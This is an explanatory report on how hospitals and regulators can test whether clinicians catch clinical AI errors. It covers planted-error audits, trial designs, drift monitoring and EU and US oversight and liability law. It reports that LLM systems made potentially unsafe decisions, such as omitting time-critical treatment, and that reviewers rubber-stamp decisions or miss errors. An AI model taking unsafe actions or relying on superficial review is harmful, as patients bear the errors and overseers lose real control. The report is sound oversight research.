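Utah's pilots rely heavily on concordance, the share of cases in which a physician agrees with the AI. Concordance doesn't show whether the AI is accurate, whether reviewers catch its errors, or whether patients do better. In this table of invented data, a reviewer at each clinic checks 1,000 AI decisions and changes 40, so concordance is 96% at every clinic.

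| Clinic | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 35 | 80 |
| C | 200 | 38 | 2 | 164 |

Review removes most of the errors at clinic A but adds 30 errors at clinic B. At clinic C, the system performs poorly and review barely improves it. A reviewer who approved every AI decision without reading it would reach 100% concordance with the AI.

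A high catch rate doesn't guarantee better patient outcomes. In Kenya, AI Consult improved clinical officers' decisions, but its trial couldn't establish that it reduced treatment failures. Few developers have tried to measure whether their devices improve outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Three is very few, even allowing that the search may have missed some trials and that a program that outlines an organ on a scan may not need a mortality trial.

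### Shadow mode

Shadow mode puts no patient at risk, but it gives the weakest evidence about review. The hospital connects the AI to live records and stores each output where the treating clinicians can't see it. Experts later compare the outputs with what turned out to be true. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an intermediate phase between development and clinical use. Shadow mode tests the AI on the hospital's current patients, scanners and missing data, which is how Kelly and colleagues found that their mammography threshold was out of date.

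The experts need to compare the outputs with a later diagnosis or their own blinded judgement, because comparing them only with the clinicians' decisions would measure concordance again. They also need to check some cases where the AI and the clinician agreed, since both may have been wrong.

Shadow mode works better for readings than for plans. If the AI would have ordered a CT scan that nobody ordered, there is no result, so nobody can tell what the AI would have done next. Shadow mode also can't show whether reviewers catch errors, because no reviewer sees the output. A hospital could ask clinicians to review the stored outputs a day later, but clinicians who know their answers won't affect care may check more or less carefully than usual.

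### Planting known errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows which errors a reviewer has missed. If testers plant the errors, they know the right answers in advance and can count the misses. Several experiments described earlier did this with simulated cases, and Evans and colleagues inserted 100 mammograms with known results into routine screening.

Suppose a group of physicians reviews 1,000 AI-recommended prescription renewals a week. Each week, the software adds 20 test cases to their queue, for which a panel has already agreed on the right answers. The AI's recommendation is wrong in five of them, which test the catch rate, and right in the other 15, which test the false overturn rate. After 20 weeks, the physicians have reviewed 100 test cases with wrong recommendations and 300 with right ones.

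If reviewers catch 60 of the errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 69%. If they wrongly overturn six of the correct recommendations, the true false overturn rate probably lies between 0.9% and 4.3%. Across both ranges, the AI error rate at which review breaks even could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 8%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false overturn rate, so a hospital with a fairly accurate AI should plant many more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

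The main danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. If testers alter the recommendation for a real patient and the software then fails to intercept the order, the patient may take the wrong drug. It is safer to build test cases from closed records under invented names, and to have the pharmacy software reject any order with a test number. These cases can still harm real patients indirectly, by taking up reviewers' time or by leaking into billing and research data. A hospital can limit both risks if it does the following:

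- caps test cases at about 2% of the queue
- stops adding them when real patients are waiting too long
- tells the reviewer the right answer as soon as they have decided
- removes each case from the system afterwards

The test errors also need to resemble the ones the AI makes. A test built from obvious errors, such as tenfold overdoses, will overstate the catch rate. Past audits are the best source of realistic errors, and the test should include omissions, such as a prescription renewal that ignores an overdue kidney test.

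Planting errors to test reviewers can also raise the share of errors they catch. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and planted errors make up another half a percent of the queue, reviewers encounter errors about one and a half times as often as before, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Reviewers should also be told that the programme exists, because secret tests would damage trust, and knowing about it may make them more alert. If the hospital stops testing after a few months, the catch rate may therefore fall below the measured one. The higher rate is accurate if the hospital keeps planting errors permanently.

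### Comparing AI alone, one review and two

The strongest study design randomly assigns cases to different amounts of review. One group gets the AI's decision alone, another gets the AI with one reviewer, and a third gets the AI with two reviewers and an arbitrator. Experts then judge the final decisions without knowing which group each came from, because knowing that two physicians approved a decision may make them more lenient.

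To protect patients, the clinic can treat every group's output as a draft and have a separate clinician make the actual decision. This is expensive, and reviewers who know about the extra clinician may be less careful.

The earlier illustrative reviewers would give final error rates of 5% for the AI alone, 3.9% with one reviewer and 1.9% with two and an arbitrator. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

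n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| AI alone (5%) and one reviewer (3.9%) | 5,500 |
| One reviewer (3.9%) and two with an arbitrator (1.9%) | 1,100 |
| AI alone (5%) and two with an arbitrator (1.9%) | 540 |

Three groups of 5,500 cases make 16,500, so having two experts judge each case would require 33,000 judgements, which few hospitals could afford.

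A version that needs fewer expert judgments compares the AI's decision with the reviewer's on the same cases. Where the reviewer left the decision alone, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't affect the difference in error rates. The illustrative reviewer corrects errors in 3% of all cases and introduces them in 1.9%, so about 3,200 cases would be enough. Experts would need to judge only the 160 or so that the reviewer changed, with the AI's and the reviewer's decisions shown in random order. This comparison shows whether review reduces errors overall, but not the catch rate, because nobody looks for the errors that the reviewer left in place.

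Both calculations assume that all reviewers are equally good. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 275 cases each, and outcomes for the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.01. Their 5,500 cases then carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. If 100 reviewers handled 55 cases each, the same total would carry about as much information as 3,600 independent cases, so recruiting more reviewers is better than giving each one more cases.

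A trial needs far more patients to show that checks reduce harm than to show that they reduce errors. If one wrong renewal in 20 causes harm, cutting the error rate from 5% to 3.9% lowers the rate of harm from 0.25% to about 0.2%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 115,000 patients in each group. For common, low-risk decisions, a hospital will probably have to settle for good evidence on errors and watch for harm after launch.

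### A right diagnosis reached through unsafe decisions

All these designs depend on what the experts count as an error. If they grade only the final diagnosis, they can miss many errors. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital.

The researchers divided the admissions into 457 checkpoints, usually one for each day with new results. At each checkpoint, each of the seven AI systems received the evidence available by then, but none of the clinicians' assessments or plans. It recommended tests, treatments and a next step, such as discharge, and at the last checkpoint it also gave a final diagnosis. The systems included general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, smaller medical models, and agents that combined several specialist roles.

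People with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of complete paths through an admission. Three of them scored each decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 3. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. A decision with a harm score of 2 or 3 counted as potentially unsafe, meaning it carried a credible risk of clinically significant harm. Examples could include leaving out an antiplatelet drug on the first day or planning to send a high-risk patient home too early.

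Chen and colleagues repeated the audit on American hospital records and on published teaching cases, with four of the seven systems.

| Cases | Checkpoints | Paths with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision | Paths with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 cardiology admissions, China | 457 | 55.2% | 24.8% |
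| 96 cardiology admissions, United States | 553 | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| 108 teaching cases, several specialties | 288 | 39.6% | 24.3% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese admissions, made at least one potentially unsafe decision before reaching 35.2% of those diagnoses. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting a time-critical action (42.0%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%). Decisions didn't become safer as evidence accumulated, with 23.0% potentially unsafe at admission and 29.0% at the last decision before discharge.

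A single potentially unsafe decision puts a path in the unsafe group, so longer stays have more chances to be counted as unsafe. That may explain part of the gap between the sources, since the American admissions had the most checkpoints and the teaching cases the fewest. The sample was also small, so the true rate behind the 55.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 67%.

These figures don't mean the AI would have harmed more than half of the patients. Nobody followed its advice, and a nurse or doctor might have stopped many of the bad decisions. The audit also didn't compare the AI with clinicians making the same decisions from the same evidence, so it can't show whether a doctor would have been safer.

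The raters also agreed only slightly on which errors were potentially unsafe. When ten of them judged the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement was 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physician-led ratings. Anyone who reports a harm rate should therefore also report who set the standard and how often the raters agreed.

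The main finding still seems sound, because it doesn't depend on the exact percentage. If only final diagnoses are evaluated, a system can leave out an urgent treatment for two days, then name the right disease and get full marks.

### Correcting the AI

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a reviewer objects. They took each path up to the AI's first serious error and reran the next two checkpoints with different feedback. In one version, they told the AI only that its decision "was not accepted" and that it should reconsider. In another, they described the problem, the right action and the clinical reason, listed acceptable next steps, and withdrew any false facts. Raters judged 150 errors, 50 from each source of cases, without seeing which feedback the AI had received.

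| Result | Bare rejection | Correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| The AI resolved the error at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| It resolved the error with a defensible decision that was not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The simplest explanation for the first row is that a bare rejection contains almost no information. A treatment plan can be wrong in dozens of ways, and an AI told only to reconsider may change the part that was right. The correction's layout hardly mattered, since the same content in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

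An AI can be expected to do better after somebody gives it the right answer, but it still failed to fix the error in about a quarter of cases, which is more worrying. The 73.6% figure also doesn't measure how often errors are caught, because the experiment starts after somebody has noticed the error, and noticing it is often the hardest part in a clinic.

New problems were also more common after a full correction than after a bare rejection, by 10.5 percentage points (confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues found few corrections that were themselves risky, and suspect that the AI keeps following a correction after new results have made it out of date. For example, if a physician writes on Monday that the patient needs more fluid, the AI may still be giving fluid on Wednesday, when the lungs are filling up. Consistent with this, claims that the latest evidence didn't support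 made up 21.0% of the new problems after a correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. By a rough calculation, that accounts for only about a third of the difference, so there is probably another cause.

This suggests that a hospital review screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons fails to capture much of what the reviewer knows. A short written reason takes longer, but the AI can use it and an auditor can read it later. Someone should also check the AI's next few decisions after a correction, because a system that has just fixed one error is not yet safe to run without review.

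### Audit samples and override logs

After launch, clinicians can judge only a fraction of the decisions. They can check risky decisions more often than the rest, but must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions in a month, of which 500 are dose changes. Auditors check 100 dose changes and find ten errors. They also check 200 of the other decisions, chosen at random, and find two. Scaling up each result gives about 50 errors among all the dose changes and about 95 among the other 9,500 decisions. The best estimate is therefore 145 errors in 10,000, or about 1.5%. Pooling the two samples would give 12 errors in 300, or 4%, which is too high because dose changes make up a third of the decisions checked but only 5% of all decisions. The 1.5% estimate is still rough, since two errors in 200 are consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to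 3.6% among the other decisions.

Override logs cover every decision and cost almost nothing, but if overrides fall from 8% to 3%, the rate alone doesn't show whether the AI improved or the reviewers stopped checking. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors can distinguish the two. A useful log also records the reviewer's reason, whether they opened the patient's record, and how long they took.

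Experts can also start with the AI's bad advice and check how often it got past clinicians. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a language-model system in African primary care, where 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record, so clinicians kept out at most 42%. An override log alone would not have revealed this, because it records accepted bad advice the same way as accepted good advice.

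### Drift

A model can become less accurate without anybody altering it. This is called drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems among the causes. The obvious way to detect drift is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens to patients.

That comparison can take too long. According to *Validation is not enough*, a hospital may wait days or weeks to establish which patients had sepsis, because the answer comes from billing codes or a review of the chart. In the meantime, it can watch signals that need no diagnosis:

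- the share of missing values
- delays in the arrival of results
- the number of alerts
- the time staff take to respond to an alert

These signals are quick but ambiguous. Alerts may double because a laboratory has changed its units or because flu season has started, so someone should review actual cases when a reading is unusual.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while deteriorating at one hospital, on one generation of device or in one group of patients. Suppose a score detects 80% of sepsis cases across a hospital group, then falls to 50% at a small site with 5% of the patients. The group's overall rate drops only 1.5 points, which looks like ordinary variation.

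An AI that works can also distort the data used to evaluate it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will be recorded as false. Developers who retrain the model on such records may cause it to underestimate the risk for similar patients. Comparing similar patients with and without alerts would help measure the alerts' effect, as Penda did when it ran AI Consult in the background for half of its clinical officers.

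### Incident reports and case conferences

Some failures are discovered only when a patient or nurse reports them. Shojaei and colleagues point out that European device law requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, but the EU AI Act does not. The device rule is useful for software, which can repeat a small mistake thousands of times without any single case seeming worth investigating.

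Clinicians could discuss AI errors at morbidity and mortality conferences as they discuss human ones, but they would need different evidence. A surgeon can explain what they were thinking, but to review an AI error, clinicians need to know the exact version, the information it received, its output, and what the reviewer saw and did. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the deployed version instead of leaving this to the vendor.

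With an AI, the meeting can also do two things it can't do with a surgeon: rerun the same case with one fact changed to see what caused the error, and search past decisions for other patients affected by the same fault, some of whom may still be taking the wrong drug. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework that combines incident investigation with ways to inform patients and provide redress.

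### Decision2Care

Rerunning a case is useful only if the system's record shows what it was deciding at each step. Most medical agents leave a transcript of their reasoning and actions, but the written explanation may omit the findings that led to a decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Decision2Care, a system that avoids free text altogether.

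At each step, the software gives a model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which disease is most likely or whether to order a certain blood test. The model returns a probability for each answer, and simple rules turn the probabilities into actions, such as ordering a blood test when the probability that it is needed reaches 50%. The log records each question, the information the model was given, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can rerun any question under the same conditions.

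One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. The table shows how Decision2Care's estimate of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, changed during the work-up.

| Evidence so far | Estimated probability of a pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|
| History only | 5% |
| After the abdominal CT scan | 45% |
| After the chest CT scan | 96% |

At first, the model gave an 89% probability to an inflamed gallbladder, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. Clinicians at a case conference could see that mistake at once, and could also see that the chest scan settled the diagnosis.

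Bao and colleagues ran the system on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It was right in 86.5% of them, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for a text-based agent running on three language models. A work-up took about two seconds instead of more than 90, which makes it practical to remove one result at a time and run the case again. Removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered accuracy for pancreatitis by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. They also found four cases in which the system was confidently wrong and traced each to a single imaging report.

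This gives a reviewer a much better starting point than a fluent paragraph of reasoning, but it has limits. Rerunning a case shows which piece of evidence changed the answer, but not why the model gave it so much weight. The study also didn't measure whether clinicians catch more errors with this record than with a transcript. The structure may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since two of the three text-based versions did significantly better overall. Most of that gap came from one disease, an inflamed gallbladder, where Decision2Care often recorded gallstones without the inflammation. Other models running the same structure did better on that disease, so the weakness may come from the model Bao and colleagues chose.

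### What hospitals do now

Published evidence of monitoring after launch is scarce. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a post published on 26 November, reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The post doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. A hospital may also supervise its AI without describing this in a paper, so the finding doesn't justify the post's claim that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live.

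In another review, El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development. Some were shadow-mode or governance studies, so fewer still covered monitoring in live care, and those were mostly from radiology and high-income countries. They didn't systematically search regulators' databases or vendors' documents, which may record more monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside* makes the stronger claim that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation.

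Registries don't fill the gap. To find out which devices had been tested prospectively, Lunde had to combine the FDA's device database, a radiology catalogue, a trial registry and a search of published papers. A hospital that wants to know how a product has performed elsewhere since launch faces at least as much work.

George Eliot Hospital in England studied disagreements between clinicians and an AI that detects fractures, and reported the results in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Staff had no clear route for escalating a disagreement, and the study raised concerns about automation bias in borderline cases. The hospital turned these and other lessons into a checklist, then used it to score how ready its fracture AI and a prostate MRI project had each been at the start.

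| Part of the checklist | Fracture AI | Prostate MRI AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Workforce readiness | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

The team scored its own projects with a checklist based on those same projects, so the exact percentages mean little. But the ranking is believable. Information governance received full marks, while the hospital worked out much of its monitoring only after problems appeared.

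The lack of a stop rule is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because writing one before launch takes little effort. A hospital might decide, for example, to bring back full review if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in any quarter, or if the number of alerts doubles in a week and nobody can explain why within a day. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary at first, but setting them early means staff don't have to agree on what counts as a failure while one is happening.

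## Who must review, and who answers when review fails

A hospital that writes a stop rule for its AI mostly does so by choice. European and American laws increasingly require a person to oversee medical AI or make the final decision, but rarely specify how well that person must do it. If review fails and a patient is harmed, courts decide who pays, largely under rules written for doctors and physical products.

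### What the EU asks of makers and hospitals

The EU AI Act splits human oversight between the provider, usually the software's maker, and the deployer, usually the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the maker's part. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable them to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
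- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so it doesn't plainly forbid the prostate MRI workflow described earlier, in which a confident negative from the AI is final. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so each screening programme can still choose whether to use double reading for mammograms.

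According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the AI Act.

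Article 26 comes close to the four conditions for effective review that van de Sande and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't mention time. "Necessary support" could include time, though the same article leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A hospital could assign a competent, trained and fully authorised doctor to approve 600 recommendations a day and argue that it had complied.

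The duty concerning automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning but doesn't control the length of the queue, which the hospital sets. Awareness of the bias may not help much either, since planted errors lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had trained in evaluating AI output critically.

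### Two sets of rules for one device

An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says this covers the vast majority of AI devices, so their makers must satisfy both sets of rules. The two overlap on matters such as documentation and monitoring, but Shojaei and colleagues, who compared them for prostate MRI software, found the human oversight duties almost entirely in the AI Act.

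Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, enacted the delay described earlier. The duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, including emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products.

A system already on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged product from 2027 without taking on the new oversight duties.

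The regulation also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects patients well enough that parts of the AI Act can be limited. These limits can apply to the maker's duties in Article 14 but not to the hospital's duties in Article 26. If Shojaei and colleagues are right, device law contains little that could replace Article 14.

According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and stop applying the high-risk requirements directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead have to write equivalent requirements into device law. So hospitals planning for 2028 know roughly what oversight they will have to provide, but their suppliers can't be sure which law will govern device design.

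### An American exemption that depends on review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review advice can take software out of device regulation altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
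- It supports or advises a health professional, rather than a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The earlier version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It kept the condition on independent review, which comes from the statute. According to FDA guidance quoted in The Regulatory Review, clinicians are expected to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment".

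The American exemption depends on whether the software lets clinicians review its output, and developers don't have to show that clinicians catch its errors. Software might satisfy the fourth condition by displaying its sources and reasoning. But when dermatology physicians reviewed CORA's answers, they usually switched from a correct answer to a wrong one if they thought a citation supported the wrong one. The EU requires human oversight in addition to device approval, whereas the US treats the opportunity for oversight as a reason not to require approval. The American approach seems riskier, given how poorly clinicians have caught planted errors.

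### State laws and a signature every 1.2 seconds

Several states require a licensed person to make certain decisions. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny care under a health plan as medically unnecessary. Texas bars the firms that review claims for insurers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each of these denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Illinois requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapy plan that an AI generates. Utah, by contrast, waived its own rules for Doctronic.

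State laws on denials don't protect everyone, because federal law generally exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical claims themselves. These employers' plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

Doctors who are required to decide a case can also sign off without reviewing it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reports an example. The insurer Cigna used software that compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

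Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, mostly inexpensive services. The review took place after treatment, so the company said it didn't deny anyone care, and a doctor who had used the wrong code could resubmit the claim.

The reply answers the charge that Cigna withheld treatment, though a patient can still end up with the bill. It doesn't show that the doctors reviewed anything. 1.2 seconds was far too short to review a claim that needed medical judgement. If mismatched codes were enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature only made the process appear to comply with rules that call for medical judgement.

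Human review of coverage decisions can make a large difference. In the Medicare pilot in Texas described earlier, clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI hadn't approved. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, the American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians with appropriate expertise to review coverage decisions. But Cigna's reviewers were also physicians, and expertise doesn't help if the reviewer never opens the file. Arizona's requirement of individual review is harder to meet by signing cases in batches, although an inspector would still need the time records to prove a breach.

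### When a patient asks for a person

European patients have a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception applies, such as the person's consent, they can normally still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A clinician's signature can take a decision outside this protection only if the clinician really influences the outcome.

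Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for uses listed in the Act. This duty doesn't cover diagnostic software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

American patients have stronger rights to challenge decisions by insurers than by clinics. Under the Affordable Care Act, most privately insured patients can appeal a denial to the insurer and then, if the denial involved medical judgement, to an independent outside reviewer. Patients have no comparable general right to demand that a doctor redo an AI's diagnosis, although Doctronic's agreement with Utah lets patients ask for a physician at any point.

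A right to request review is a weak substitute for routine review because it depends on patients suspecting a mistake. Patients have a reason to appeal a large bill but not a falsely reassuring scan result.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

In malpractice cases, courts generally ask whether a clinician did what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. A clinician who follows wrong AI advice can't simply blame the software, since the court will ask whether a careful colleague would have noticed the error. A clinician who overrides correct advice may have had good reasons, but the patient's lawyer can show the court the software's dated warning. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) warns that the standard of care may come to include AI, which could also put clinicians who don't use it at legal risk.

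A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, which might include installing a model without testing it locally or ignoring a rise in errors. The developer is harder to hold liable in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law, and a developer can argue that the clinician's independent decision caused the harm. Clinician review, which can exempt a program from FDA regulation, can therefore also help its developer in court.

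European law is becoming tougher on developers. A new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

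An experiment suggests that overriding a correct AI is especially legally risky for an American doctor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

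| What participants heard about AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use any | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Support for the radiologist was about 14 to 17 percentage points lower when a correct AI had disagreed than when no AI was used. When the AI had made the same mistake, support was at most slightly higher than without AI. In the brain bleed case, participants were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so disclosing a system's limits may protect a doctor who had good reason to override it.

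The participants read short descriptions individually, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. An earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), had broadly similar results. Physicians lowered their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect them similarly.

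Fear of liability may push reviewers to accept an AI's warnings, even false ones. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the AI flagged her mammogram is unlikely to be sued, but if a radiologist clears a flagged woman who turns out to have cancer, the AI's warning will be on file. Reviewers could therefore miss less disease but order more needless tests.

### The AMA's division of responsibility

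The AMA's framework, published on 29 October 2026, gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against a tool when they have no say in much of how companies build it and hospitals install it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover another's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a fault in the developer's model.

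The framework addresses Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint that using clinicians as a failsafe moves responsibility from developers to doctors. The emphasis has clearly changed since a 2025 AMA panel, where one speaker said that physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. The AMA represents physicians and so has an interest in limiting their liability, but the argument is still good, because a doctor can't inspect a model's training data or refuse an overnight update.

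Dividing responsibility by control is sensible because it holds whoever could have prevented an error responsible for it. If a dose calculator fails for patients with kidney disease and the developer knew, the developer should answer for it. If the developer warned the hospital but the hospital never told its staff, the hospital should. A doctor who saw a clear warning for the patient and dismissed it has much less of an excuse than one who was never warned.

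Many cases will be harder than these because several parties share responsibility. A doctor who has 40 seconds per case and misses a subtle error was careless in one sense, but the hospital set that pace, perhaps relying on the developer's accuracy claims. Each of the three can blame the other two, and the patient may need expert evidence on medicine, software and hospital management to win a lawsuit. Patients would need much less of this evidence if they could recover full damages from any responsible party and leave the parties to divide the cost among themselves.

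The software can't pay a share of the cost, whether or not a state licenses it. In November 2026, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* set out a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) is less concerned with blame after the event than with spreading oversight more widely beforehand. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* states that "Clinician checks output" is not enough, and describes four "loops" that need people with relevant expertise:

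| Loop | What people oversee |
|---|---|
| Design | How clinicians and patients help shape the tool |
| Clinical | Who sees the output, and whether they accept, change or override it |
| Governance | Which tools the organisation deploys, on what evidence, and who approves them |
| Learning | Who monitors the tool, detects drift and answers for updates |

AMIA wants the strictest regulation for fully autonomous systems and wants humans, not just a second AI, to review a system's explanations and documentation. It prefers one federal law to differing state rules. It mostly leaves liability open, asking policymakers to clarify it through testing and analysis. Its loops help find gaps, such as a tool whose updates nobody monitors, but they don't set a standard that a hospital could fail to meet.

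### What a duty of effective review would specify

A review duty would need numerical requirements to make it clear when a hospital had failed to meet it. The table applies such a duty to a service in which physicians approve prescription renewals that an AI recommends. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set them separately for each task.

| Requirement | Example | What an inspector would check |
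|---|---|---|
| Time | An approval doesn't count unless the reviewer opened the patient's record | Time stamps and access logs |
| Caseload | No more than 20 renewals an hour | Each reviewer's queue |
| Training | Practice on 50 past cases, including the system's known failures, repeated after major updates | Scores by software version |
| Authority | The reviewer can block a renewal, and their pay doesn't depend on approvals | Contracts and software settings |
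| Catch rate | Reliably above 50% | Results on at least 100 planted errors |
| False overturn rate | Low enough that review reduces errors overall | Results on planted correct recommendations |

The last two rows matter most because they measure what review achieves. A reviewer can leave a record open for three minutes while answering email, and one who scored well in training may still miss errors at the end of a long shift. If a hospital can prove that its reviewers catch most planted errors and wrongly change few correct decisions, a regulator has little reason to monitor how long they spend on each case. The limits on time and caseload would be most useful where there is no good test yet, or for quickly identifying reviewers who approve a case every second.

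The Pakistani trial and the drafted-message study suggest that many current arrangements might fail a test like this. A hospital that fails could stop counting review as a safeguard and restrict the AI instead.

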